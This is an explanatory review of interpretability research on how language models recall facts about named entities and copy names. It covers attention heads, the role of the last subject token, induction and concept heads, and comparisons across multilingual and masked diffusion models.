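Blocking the last subject token removed nearly half of the extractions, and blocking the rest of the subject removed some more. Even without access to any subject token, attention still produced the answer for more than a quarter of prompts. In some of these cases, other tokens may already have picked up information about the subject, and in others the rest of the prompt may be enough to predict the answer.

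Geva and colleagues measured how often a head's own weights link the subject to the answer. They multiplied each head's value and output matrices together and calculated which words the head would promote if given a token's embedding. For 30.2 percent of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, they found a head that linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. One such head linked "iPod" to "Apple", and another linked "ito", the end of the baseball player Barry Zito's name, to "pitcher".

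In GPT-2 XL these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. A few heads each encoded hundreds of associations, such as "Korea" with "Seoul". For "Space Needle", such a head could in principle supply "Seattle" from a state at "le" that identifies the tower but does not contain the city.

Some of the links look more like heuristics than facts about the subject. For Philippus van Limborch, a head linked "van" to "Amsterdam", which is a reasonable guess for any Dutch name. The test uses the embeddings of single tokens, so it favours associations of this kind and can miss a head that responds only to the full name.

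*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, attention carries a large vector from the subject to the last token. *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (2025) swapped weights between a fine-tuned model and its original version to trace newly learned facts. The fine-tuned models retrieved some of this information while processing the entity and some in later layers while generating the answer, so the same model can recall facts at both the last subject token and the prediction position.

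### Several contributions to one answer

A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so researchers can split it into the part that came from each token. For head h at the prediction position t, the contribution of an earlier position j is

contribution(h, j) = w(t, j) · v(j) · O

where w is the attention weight, v is the head's value vector at j, and O is the matrix that converts it back to the size of a hidden state. Multiplying the result by a word's output vector, after the model's usual scaling, shows how much token j directly raises or lowers that word's score through head h.

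Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used this method to sort attention heads in Pythia 2.8B. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They called a head a subject head if its average contribution to the right answer from the subject tokens was more than ten times that from the relation words, and a relation head if the reverse was true. They called heads between these thresholds mixed heads.

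Subject heads promote facts about the subject even when those facts don't fit the prompt. One subject head still promoted "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, and the subject has almost no effect on which ones. Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top relation heads with outputs from other prompts, and performance did not fall on average. This supports the view that these heads carry no information about the particular subject. The MLPs at the prediction position also promoted many answers of the right kind without favouring the correct one.

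The right answer ranks first because both the subject heads and the relation heads support it. Suppose the subject heads add 2 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 points each to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has 4 points and the others have 2. Pythia's runners-up show traces of this addition. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", it ranked "France" first, followed by "Belgium", which fits only the relation, and "Paris", which fits only the tower.

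This differs from Geva and colleagues' account, in which the prediction position uses the relation to select one attribute from the subject's state. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Chughtai and colleagues found that the relation can influence how strongly a subject head attends to the subject. But a model that adds up partial evidence doesn't need to select an attribute precisely.

Mixed heads complicate the role of the last subject token. Even the part of their output that came from the relation words often favoured the correct answer, because information about the subject had already spread to those words. Chughtai and colleagues did not study this spread in detail or measure how much each mechanism matters, and they call the boundaries between the types somewhat arbitrary. Their prompts mostly have common, categorical answers, such as sports and countries, which are the easiest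 for relation words to suggest.

#### What individual tokens say about the relation

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, used the same split to find where a model gets information about the relation. They had four Llama and Qwen models fill in two names missing from a text. They then trained a linear probe on the attention contributions just before the second name to tell which of five relations, such as parent and child, connected the two names.

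The probe was right 90 to 91 percent of the time when given each head's full contribution, which combines all earlier tokens, and about 65 percent of the time when given only the part that came from the last token of the first name. Chance was 20 percent. That token therefore supplies some information about the relation, perhaps partly because certain kinds of subject suggest certain relations. The full text with its blanks also came earlier in the prompt, so the name's tokens could already have contained information from the words that express the relation.

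The gap between 65 and 90 percent does not show how much of the answer comes from elsewhere, because the probe identifies the relation, not the missing name. Popovič and Färber also scored individual words by how much they supported the probe's choice. For the relation between a bridge and a river, words like "crosses" and "Bridge" scored highest. They point out that these scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's computation.

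#### Damaging the relation instead of the subject

*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeated causal tracing, adding noise to the relation words and leaving the subject intact. In GPT-2 XL, restoring outputs at the last relation token raised the answer's probability by an average of 2.23 percentage points across layers, and by at most 0.06 points at any other position. The last relation token in these prompts is also the prediction position, so restoring it was bound to have some advantage. Words related to the relation also became more common among the top-scoring tokens for the hidden state at that position, until about layer 36 of 48.

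This result helps explain a side effect of editing. After a ROME edit changes the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British in a model, the model may also give British answers to questions about his wife. ROME edits the model at the last subject token, and when the relation comes after the name, the edit can affect any question about Reus.

### The relation arrives before the entity

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured this order with activation patching in four newer models. The prompts had the form "The capital of France is", where the paper calls "France" the entity. Of the eight types of prompt, two covered countries' capitals and official languages, one covered chemical symbols, and five covered word forms, such as the past tense of "walk", or opposites.

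In the first test, Agarwal replaced the state at the prediction position with one from another prompt. For the relation, the other prompt asked for the official language of France, and the patch succeeded if the model answered "French" instead of "Paris". For the entity, the other prompt asked for the capital of Japan, and the patch succeeded if the model answered "Tokyo". The onset is the first layer where the success rate exceeds 40 percent both there and at the next layer tested.

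| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 |

The gaps are 31 to 44 percent of each model's depth. Their size depends on the threshold, ranging from 10 to 20 layers at a threshold of 20 percent and from 4 to 10 layers at 50 percent. The order was the same in every model at all four thresholds.

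Another test changed both the relation and the entity by patching from "The official language of Japan is" into "The capital of France is". In middle layers, the model mostly answered "French", which combines the new relation with the old entity. At each model's best layer, this happened in 79 to 86 percent of trials, and the model gave the other prompt's answer, "Japanese", in at most 11 percent. In late layers, "Japanese" became the main answer.

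In the middle layers, the patch had therefore moved the relation without the entity. The late result is harder to interpret, because "Japanese" is the other prompt's answer. If the late patch had moved only the entity, the model should have answered "Tokyo", the capital of Japan, but Agarwal did not report that outcome separately. The late patch may therefore have moved the answer itself, as Geva and colleagues' extraction results suggest.

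#### Swapping the entity at its own position

The late arrival could mean that the model does not process the entity until then. To test this, Agarwal took 83 pairs of prompts with the same relation but different entities and swapped the state at either the entity token or the prediction position.

| Swapped state | Success in early layers | Success in late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Entity token | 90–100% | 2–4% |
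| Prediction position | about 2.4% | 88–97% |

A rate of 2.4 percent corresponds to 2 of the 83 pairs. The reversal came within about two layers of the entity onset in every model. Up to that point, the model relied on the entity token for the information that distinguishes France from Japan. After that, the prediction position already held what the model needed.

As in causal tracing, the architecture largely determines the results in the earliest and latest layers. If "France" is a single token, replacing its state before the first layer is equivalent to typing "Japan" instead, so success in the earliest layers is not evidence that the model has retrieved anything. We learn more from how many layers the entity token's state continues to determine the prediction, and how abruptly the state at the prediction position then begins to determine it instead.

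#### Were the entities single tokens?

Agarwal treats each entity as one position and does not report how many tokens each one has. The paper's examples, such as "France", "walk" and "gold", are common words that tokenizers often leave whole. The high success rate in the earliest layers also suggests that most entities were single tokens. In a longer name such as "Space Needle", replacing only "le" in those layers would leave "Space" and "Need" in place, and the model would receive a mixture of two names.

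The results therefore provide little evidence about how a model combines the tokens of a name or which token ends up holding the facts. If a name has several tokens, swapping the last one should work poorly at first, improve once the model has combined them, and fail after the information has moved elsewhere. Agarwal's data do not cover the first part of this sequence.

Single-token subjects also seem to behave differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) ran causal tracing on 100 sentences with single-token subjects. In every model tested, the effect at the word right after the subject increased. The suggested reason is that one position gives the model too little room to accumulate facts, so it continues at the next one. If so, the model may rely more on the words after a single-token subject than on those after "Space Needle".

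Word order is another limit. In all eight templates the relation comes before the entity, unlike in "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the name comes first. The state at "France" can therefore already reflect the word "capital" and might even contain "Paris". The entity swap kept the relation the same in both prompts, so it can't show whether the swapped state held a country, its capital or both.

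### When the answer depends on an earlier date

Most of these experiments use facts with one answer, but some answers depend on the date. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid but becomes Juventus if the year is changed to 2020. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and DeepSeek families. They kept only cases in which the model was right for at least two years that had different answers.

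The first experiment used attention knockout to find which tokens take information from the year. Blocking the subject tokens from attending to the year in early to middle layers lowered the probability of the correct answer. Blocking the prediction position from attending to the year lowered it from the middle layers onward. Blocking the relation words from attending to the year had much less effect.

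So the year reaches the answer by two routes, one of them through the name. To test that route, Niwa and colleagues took the state at the last subject token from the 2010 prompt and inserted it into the 2020 prompt. The 2010 answer's score rose and the 2020 answer's score fell, while the scores of the correct answers for other years changed little. The effect was largest in the middle layers.

Most of the change in the name's state between two years was specific to the subject, rather than a general marker for the year that later layers use to choose a club. To test this, the researchers averaged the difference between the same two years over other subjects and added the result to the state. This recovered at most 10 percent of the difference in scores between the two prompts, compared with 24 to 38 percent for the subject's real state.

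They also looked for the heads that read this state by selecting those whose attention to the last subject token depended most on the relation. Removing what these heads carried from that token changed the model's top answer in 52 to 67 percent of prompts. Removing similar contributions from randomly chosen heads changed it in 8 to 12 percent. This confirms that predictions in newer models also depend on reading the last subject token, at least for facts that change over time.

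#### The direct route

On the other route, the year's signal goes directly to the prediction position. When Niwa and colleagues transferred only this signal from one prompt to the other, it recovered 37 to 49 percent of the score difference, but almost none when they also held the MLPs at that position fixed. These MLPs evidently use the year to favour one answer over another. Chughtai and colleagues found that MLPs in Pythia were less selective and raised the scores of many possible answers about equally, but their study did not cover facts that change over time.

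The two routes work in parallel. When only one was open at a time, their effects added up to within 5 percent of the effect with both open in three models, and within 7 percent in the fourth. Both routes helped on 73 to 82 percent of the prompts that at least one helped. The route through the name supplied 64 to 75 percent of the combined effect for questions about political and other offices, but only 20 to 46 percent for questions about sports teams.

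#### The subject's state is not fixed

The information a model adds when it recognises a name depends on the preceding text. For example, the state at the end of "Cristiano Ronaldo" varies with the year mentioned before it, and this difference affects which club the model names. Averaging a subject's states over many texts, as ROME does to build its key, may therefore remove information that matters for a particular prompt.

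Some of the information at the last subject token may not depend on context. Google DeepMind found that Pythia could look up an athlete's sport from the name alone, and a player's sport rarely changes from year to year. Early layers may add much the same facts in every context, and middle layers may then adjust the ones that depend on the date. Nobody has measured how much of a subject's state stays the same across contexts.

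The order of the prompt matters too, because in "Cristiano Ronaldo, in 2010, played for", the model would have to use the year at a position after the name. Niwa and colleagues tested only English prompts that begin with the year, since moving it after the name would make many sentences unusual. They also did not test other conditions, such as places or descriptions that distinguish people who share a name.

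## How a model copies a name's exact tokens

By about layer 10 of Llama-2-7b, linear probes can no longer read most of a name's tokens from the state at the name's last token. Yet the model can repeat names exactly, as well as strings of random tokens that it cannot have memorised in training.

The model can copy a name's exact tokens partly because attention can still read earlier positions. To write "Space" again, the model can attend to the earlier position of "Space", where Feucht and colleagues found a much smaller drop in probe accuracy than at the end of the name, or no drop. An attention head reads the current state at that position, not the original embedding, so the token's identity has to stay usable there until the layers that copy it.

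The last token is harder to explain. The probes can no longer recover "le" at its own position either, and no earlier position contains it. The model might still read "le" from its own position in a form that the probes miss, or from a copy at a later position such as "is". It might also complete the name from memory after writing "Space" and "Need".

### Finding the next token by matching

The best-known copying mechanism uses induction heads, attention heads that continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht et al., 2025) describes how they work. Suppose a text mentions the Space Needle and later contains "Space" again. At the first mention, a "previous-token head" records in the state at "Need" that "Space" came before it. At the second "Space", an induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the probability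 of "Need" as the next token. After the model writes "Need", the same process can produce "le".

The heads don't need to recognise the name, so this also works for random tokens. Şahin and colleagues point out that previous-token heads can also be useful for detokenization. The same early heads could therefore help the model both recognise a name and copy it token by token.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested whether induction depends on previous-token heads. Removing eight of them from Pythia 1B lowered accuracy on a synthetic induction task from 4.05 percent to zero, while removing a matched set of random heads left it at 4.40 percent. This supports the account, but the model could barely do the task even with all its heads. In OLMoE, removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy from 4.80 to 0.30 percent, but removing random heads also lowered it, to 1.30 percent.

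Lists of copying heads are usually incomplete. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much better a model predicts a block of 128 random tokens the second time it appears. Five known induction heads produced only 60.8 percent of the improvement. Other heads in the same group accounted for much of the rest, although each had almost no effect alone.

### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy words

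In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues proposed that models have a second way of copying. They distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy a representation of a whole word or name. The term "dual-route" comes from a theory of reading in which people either sound out a word from its letters or recognise it as a whole. Some people with brain injuries can read only by recognising whole words, and one such patient read "canary" as "parrot".

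To find concept heads, Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that help the model predict the token after the next one. The word "waxwing", for example, consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The clean prompt contains a sequence of random tokens ending in "bar", then "waxwing", then a new line with the same random sequence followed by "w". In the corrupted prompt, different random tokens replace everything before the new line, so there is no "waxwing" to copy.

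The experimenter takes one head's output at the second "bar" in the clean run and inserts it at the same place in the corrupted run. The next token, "w", is already in both prompts. If the probability of "ax" after "w" rises, the head's output must have contained information about more than the next token. The score is

concept copying score = average of [P(second token, with patch) − P(second token, without patch)]

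They averaged this over 1,024 subjects from CounterFact. For token heads, they used random sequences in place of names and measured the first token:

token copying score = average of [P(first token, with patch) − P(first token, without patch)]

They calculated both scores for every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Few heads ranked near the top on both. Across all heads, the two scores were negatively correlated in three models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. To check that concept heads don't simply copy several tokens at once, they also measured the second token of random sequences. The largest effects there were at most a third as large as those for names.

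Single heads have small effects. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b, in layer 14, raised the probability of the second token by 0.11 percentage points, but its score was about ten times that of the next head. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking heads than for estimating how much of a name any one head copies.

Concept heads were mostly in early to middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and often in late layers. The test may contribute to this difference. The experimenter patches at "bar" but measures the prediction one position later. Attention in a later layer has to carry the information across, so a head in the last layer cannot score on this test, whatever it copies.

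#### Where the heads attend

The two kinds of head also tend to attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane". So the concept heads read from the position where the model has combined the tokens into a whole word.

Feucht and colleagues measured this with random text containing names of two to five tokens. In Llama-2-7b, a head's token copying score correlated at 0.63 with its attention to the next token, and its concept copying score correlated at 0.44 with its attention to the last token of the name. Some heads did both, such as the third-ranked token head, which also attended to "ane". The researchers suggest that such heads may copy whatever comes next, whether it is a token or a word.

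### What happens without each kind of head

The researchers then removed the highest-scoring heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with average values. They gave the model a list of ten words followed by a second list with the last entry missing. Depending on the task, the second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies. A further task used random tokens in place of words. Each task had 1,024 prompts. The results for Llama-2-7b were:

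| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalising English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little change | Large drop |

Removing token heads damaged copying that depends on exact tokens, and removing concept heads damaged tasks that depend on meaning. The model could still copy English words after either removal, as we would expect if either kind of head can copy them. But the researchers scored only the first token of each answer, so the test doesn't show that a model without token heads can reproduce every token of a long name.

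The separation was less clean in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also damaged the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but they suggest that the two mechanisms may be partly fused in Pythia because it trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models trained on at least 2 trillion.

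#### Copying the meaning of a sentence

When the researchers removed the top 32 token heads from Llama-2-7b and asked it to repeat a literary sentence, it kept most of the meaning but changed the wording. It replaced "in many cases" with "many times", for example, and left out "not without pleasure". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a single line that does the same thing. The other models failed to write equivalent code.

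The researchers chose to remove 32 heads because this produced paraphrases without stopping the model from copying altogether. Pythia's version of the sentence lost much of the meaning with 32 heads removed and was closer to the original with only 16 removed. The examples show that a model can lose the wording and keep the meaning, but they don't show how often this happens.

Another experiment tested what concept heads carry. The researchers recorded the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian. They then inserted them into the model while it was processing a prompt to translate a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote "child" in Chinese, so the heads had evidently transferred the meaning without the Spanish or Italian spelling.

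#### Training a model to copy less

Şahin and colleagues tested whether models need exact copying to develop these other abilities. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one, they ignored prediction errors on every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier pair. This removed 31.7 percent of tokens from the training signal.

The altered model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect. The altered model still developed concept heads, and its translation accuracy averaged 6.1 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for the ordinary model. Some translation ability can therefore develop with much weaker exact copying, but the result is weak evidence about capable models because both models translated poorly.

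Accuracy at extracting a person's name from the prompt fell from 72.0 to 19.9 percent, and for organisations it fell from 54.7 to 17.8 percent. Concept heads evidently could not make up for the weaker token copying in a model of this size. A learned tendency to avoid repetition may also explain part of the fall. Six of the ten heads in the altered model that best matched earlier sequences lowered the probability of the token that should have come next.

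### Can the last token still supply its spelling?

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the weights of both kinds of head to examine states at the ends of words in Llama-2-7b. A head's value matrix V and output matrix O determine what it can copy from a state. They added up the products of these matrices for the top 80 heads of one kind,

L = Σ O V

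and multiplied each state by L. With concept heads, the resulting vectors worked well for relations of meaning, such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. The right word was the closest match 80 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the original states.

Token heads worked better for changes in a word's written form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing, so the state at the end of a word still contains some information about its form that token heads can use. But an ending like "-ing" is much less information than a word's exact tokens, and the test only required picking the right word from a limited list. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a token head could read "le" from the state at the end of "Space Needle".

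### Copying a name to answer a question

Sometimes a model has to copy a name without an earlier sequence to match. If a prompt mentions a friend called Orwell and then asks for the friend's name, nothing before "Orwell" resembles the end of the question, so the model has to work out which token to copy.

In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of copying in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They used 50 one-token names, such as "Orwell", and 50 two-token names, such as "Emily Dickinson". Each name appeared in five prompts, which presented it in contexts such as a friend's name or a name on a badge. The researchers distinguished exact answers from answers that named the right person in other words. They call the tokens around the name "context tokens".

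#### Two ways to control access to the name

The first intervention, "attention lobotomy", stops one position from reading another. Unlike attention knockout, it sets the blocked weight to zero after the head has calculated all its weights, so the other weights don't change. However, the head's total output may become unusually small.

The second, "genie-in-a-bottle", lets the prediction position read the name only within a chosen range of layers. It uses three runs:

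1. The model processes the real prompt up to the start of the range, and the experimenter saves the state at the name.
2. The experimenter inserts that state into a prompt with an unrelated token in place of the name. The model runs to the end of the range, and the experimenter saves the state at the prediction position.
3. The experimenter inserts this second state into a fresh run of the unrelated prompt, and the model finishes its answer.

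In all of these runs, the context tokens are blocked from attending to the name. He et al. tested only one-token names and excluded examples in which this blocking alone led to a wrong name or garbled text.

#### Two groups of later layers

When the model had access to only 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers, it never named the right person if those layers were in the first half of the network. It succeeded with layers in the second half, most often around layer 20 and near the end. Between those two areas, around layer 24, success fell sharply when the range was 8 or 10 layers.

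Attention lobotomy gave similar results. Blocking access to the name for eight layers caused few failures in the first half and many in the second, with the most in the same two groups. Blocking access around layer 24 did almost no harm in four of the five prompts.

These results don't establish that the groups correspond to concept heads and late token heads. The first test counted any answer that named the right person as correct, so it cannot show which layers copied the exact token. He and colleagues also did not identify individual heads.

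Early layers may still contribute indirectly. The later layers did better when the other layers could attend to the unrelated token in the name's place than when those layers could not attend to that position at all. He and colleagues conclude that early attention to the position prepares the later layers to read it, though part of the benefit may come from disrupting the model less.

#### Blocking the context tokens

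He and colleagues stopped context tokens from attending to the name but still let the prediction position read it directly. Almost half the outputs then referred to the right person by a different word, such as "George" instead of "Orwell". The model could still get the person's identity from the name's position but often failed to copy the exact token.

Some of these answers still contained the original name. He and colleagues also give "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien" as an example, so the category includes fuller versions of a name. The share of answers that lost the original wording must therefore be smaller than the category's share of almost half.

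In two of the prompts, the model often gave a wrong name or none. One prompt asked which item in a list was a person. When the list included "Nobel", the model answered "Mouse", another item in the list. In these two prompts, blocking the context tokens had also sharply reduced the prediction position's attention to the name in late layers. When that attention was restored, the model named the right person in almost every case, though sometimes in different words.

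For the same two prompts, He and colleagues let context tokens read the name in only two layers at a time. Layers 5 and 6 worked best, but layers 12 and 13 or 19 and 20 also helped substantially. Context tokens may pick up some information about the name's written form before that information becomes hard to read from the name's own tokens. This would fit with layers 5 and 6 helping most, but the researchers did not test what the context tokens picked up.

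#### When context tokens hold the name

Context tokens rarely held enough information to replace the name. When He and colleagues blocked the prediction position from reading the name but let it read the context, almost all answers were wrong. They conclude that context tokens mainly guide attention to the name.

They found an exception when they added a correct description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein". The number of correct answers rose substantially, although most were still wrong. Incorrect descriptions did not help, and "a human" helped very little. They conclude that a description can hold information about the name if it is correct and closely associated with the person.

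Guessing could explain much of this result. A model that can read only "a physicist" might well answer "Einstein", while an incorrect description or "a human" would not suggest the right person. He and colleagues argue that the descriptions are too general to guess from, since "a physicist" could also mean Newton. But everyone on their list is famous, so the model could be right just by guessing a well-known name that fits. They could test this by giving the model the same description without showing it the name.

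### One name through both routes

Suppose a prompt says that Emily Dickinson is a friend and asks for the friend's name. In Qwen3-8B, the name has two tokens, "Emily" and "Dickinson".

On the token route, a head at the prediction position attends to "Emily" and copies it. The state at the original "Dickinson" records that "Emily" came before it, so once the model has written "Emily", an induction head can find "Dickinson" and copy it too.

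On the concept route, a head attends to "Dickinson", where the state identifies the poet. Later layers turn this identity into the start of the poet's usual name, "Emily". The identity and "Emily" together then make "Dickinson" likely. This route could also produce another way of referring to the poet, much as the model wrote "George" for "Orwell".

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The state at "Emily" keeps that token's identity | Measured for other names in Llama models |
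| The state at "Dickinson" identifies the poet | Measured for other names in several models |
| Token heads copy the next token of a repeated sequence | Measured with random tokens in four models |
| Concept heads make "Dickinson" more likely after "Emily" | Measured for other names, with small effects |
| The answer depends on later layers reading the name | Measured in Qwen3-8B |
| Qwen3-8B answers the question with both kinds of head | Inferred |
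| Token heads can read "Dickinson" from its own late-layer state | Inferred, although probes mostly fail there |

An experimenter could test the inferred steps by removing each kind of head from Qwen3-8B while it answers the question and scoring "Emily" and "Dickinson" separately. Repeating the test with invented two-token names would show whether the model needs its memory of the poet to write the second token. If the model could still copy an invented surname without its concept heads, the token heads would have to be getting that surname from the prompt.

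## Whether the pattern holds in other architectures and languages

The usual explanation for why the last subject token matters is that, with one-way attention, it is the only subject token that can receive information from the whole name. If this is right, the last subject token should also matter in any other model that processes text strictly from left to right, even one without attention. It should have less of an advantage in a model whose positions can all attend to one another, because in "Space Needle", for example, information could pass from "Needle" to "Space" as easily as the other way.

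### Early attention in Qwen models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* repeated causal tracing on 17 autoregressive models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 CounterFact sentences that the models complete correctly. The last subject token was important in all four families. Restoring early MLP outputs at this token had the clearest effect in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, whereas restoring early attention outputs had the clearest effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen.

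A second test gave a different result. The researchers restored the whole hidden state at the last subject token, then held either the attention or the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. They did this at the layers where each component's effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Effect lost without clean attention outputs | Effect lost without clean MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
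| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLPs about as much as Llama does. The researchers argue that the test understates the role of attention, because information can take another route when one is blocked. In a third test, they set attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero for five layers at a time and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Removing early attention lowered this count substantially in the Qwen-based models, and the researchers conclude that these models store many facts in early attention layers.

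The three results also fit a simpler account, in which early attention supplies the name and the MLPs look up the facts. Restoring clean attention outputs would then help by giving the MLPs the right name, and removing them would leave the MLPs with nothing to look up. Corrupting attention after restoring the whole state would do little, because the state would already identify the subject. The prominence of early attention in Qwen for single-token subjects is harder to explain this way, because those subjects don't need combining. A position can attend to itself, so attention might still pass on the subject's identity, but the paper doesn't test this.

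The division between families is also not clean. Early attention contributed in GPT-2 Large too, and removing it caused a clear drop in Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers compared the models' MLP size, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, but none of these properties predicted which models would show the Qwen pattern. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* traced Qwen2.5-7B and found that MLPs contributed most and early attention was secondary. Qwen may therefore differ from other models only in how much early attention contributes, and the important position is the same.

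### Multilingual models

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) traced three models in English and up to ten other languages, leaving out languages in which a model knew too few facts. Two of the models, EuroLLM and XGLM, use one-way attention. In EuroLLM, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had a strong effect, and the pattern was very similar across languages. XGLM had no such early site, even in English, so one-way attention alone does not guarantee the pattern. Information about the subject still reached the prediction position in XGLM's later layers.

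Fierro and colleagues also tested whether a subject's representation depends on the language of the prompt. They took the state at the prediction position for "France's capital is" and inserted it into the Spanish prompt "La capital de Alemania es", which asks for the capital of Germany. At some layers, such patches made the models give the right answer for the second prompt's subject, but in English. The inserted state supplied the relation and the output language, and the Spanish name supplied the country. They conclude that subject representations are largely independent of language. The result shows at least that a request formed in English can use a subject representation formed in another language.

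#### The first subject token in mT5

The third model, mT5, is a better test of the usual explanation because all positions in its encoder, which processes the prompt, can attend to one another. The first token of a name can therefore draw on the whole name, just as the last one can. A decoder then generates the answer from left to right, using a separate set of attention layers to attend to the encoder's final states.

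Restoring states at the last subject token still had the largest effect in mT5, but the effect at the first subject token was only slightly smaller. This is close to what the explanation predicts. Fierro and colleagues measured effects in logits, which can make positions look more alike than probabilities do, but they also used logits for EuroLLM, where they report the effect only at the last subject token.

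The effect in mT5 also extended through all 24 encoder layers, whereas in one-way models it fades before the top of the network. This is probably because the decoder reads the encoder's final states, which keeps a subject's state useful up to the last encoder layer.

### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model learns to predict randomly masked tokens from the text on both sides. To write an answer, it starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over several steps. Every position can attend to every other throughout, so each token of "Space Needle" can use information from the whole name.

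*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with one-way models of similar size, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers appended eight masked positions to each prompt, added noise to the subject and measured how well restoration recovered the answer at the first masked position. In all four models, the early effect was at the last subject token and came mainly from MLPs.

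The effect was weaker in the diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. Among the third of facts that each model predicted most confidently, restoration at this site recovered at most 86 percent of the lost probability in Llama and 31 percent in LLaDA, compared with 77 percent in Qwen and 53 percent in Dream. The gap remained when the researchers compared facts that both models in a pair predicted with similar confidence. LLaDA's peak was 18 to 57 percent as high as Llama's, and Dream's was 41 to 72 percent as high as Qwen's. The researchers conclude that recall in diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions.

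#### Were these models one-way models before?

Dream's developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a model with one-way attention, so Dream could have inherited a preference for the last subject token. The same problem affects two of the three diffusion models that the researchers tested besides the main four.

| Diffusion model | Starting point | Subject token with the strongest early MLP effect |
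|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Trained from scratch | Last |
| LLaDA-1.5-8B | LLaDA-8B | Last |
| Dream-7B | Qwen2.5 | Last |
| DiffuLLaMA-7B | Llama-2 | Last |
| DiffuGPT-m | GPT-2 medium | First |

Only LLaDA gives independent evidence, because LLaDA-1.5 is the same model with some further training. LLaDA favours the last subject token, although its design does not obviously explain why. Inheritance from one-way models does not fully explain the other models' results either, since DiffuGPT-m began as a one-way model but has its strongest effect at the first subject token.

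In all three additional diffusion models, edits worked better at the last subject token than at the first, succeeding for 91 to 96 percent of facts compared with 62 to 68 percent. The first token alone is often a strong clue to the subject, so these edits don't show how much of the name is represented there, even though the gap is smaller than one might expect if only the last token represented the whole name.

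Something other than one-way attention must therefore help make the last subject token important in LLaDA. One possibility is that English names often end in the word that says what kind of thing they refer to, as in "Space Needle" and "Eiffel Tower". Another is that when the name comes first, its last token is the closest one to the rest of the prompt and the masked answer. A researcher could separate these possibilities by putting the masked answer before the name. If closeness to the answer matters, the peak should move towards the first subject token. Names in languages that put the general word first, such as Spanish "Torre Eiffel", would test the first possibility.

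The two-way models support a weaker version of the usual explanation. One-way attention makes it hard for early subject tokens to represent the whole name, and without this limit, the first token in mT5 does almost as well as the last. But LLaDA favours the last token even though it also lacks the limit.

#### When the fact leaves the subject

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, followed facts through LLaDA in more detail. They corrupted prompts by masking the subject, which is closer to what the model encounters in training than random noise is. They restored the subject's tokens as a group, so their results can't show whether the last token was special.

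From about layer 1 to layer 24, restoring the subject's states recovered 70 to 90 percent of the lost probability, while restoring the state at the masked answer position recovered almost none. This reversed between about layers 25 and 28, and in the last few layers the answer position held nearly everything needed. As in one-way models, the information stays with the subject for most of the network and then moves to the position where the model makes its prediction. Dream showed the same general pattern.

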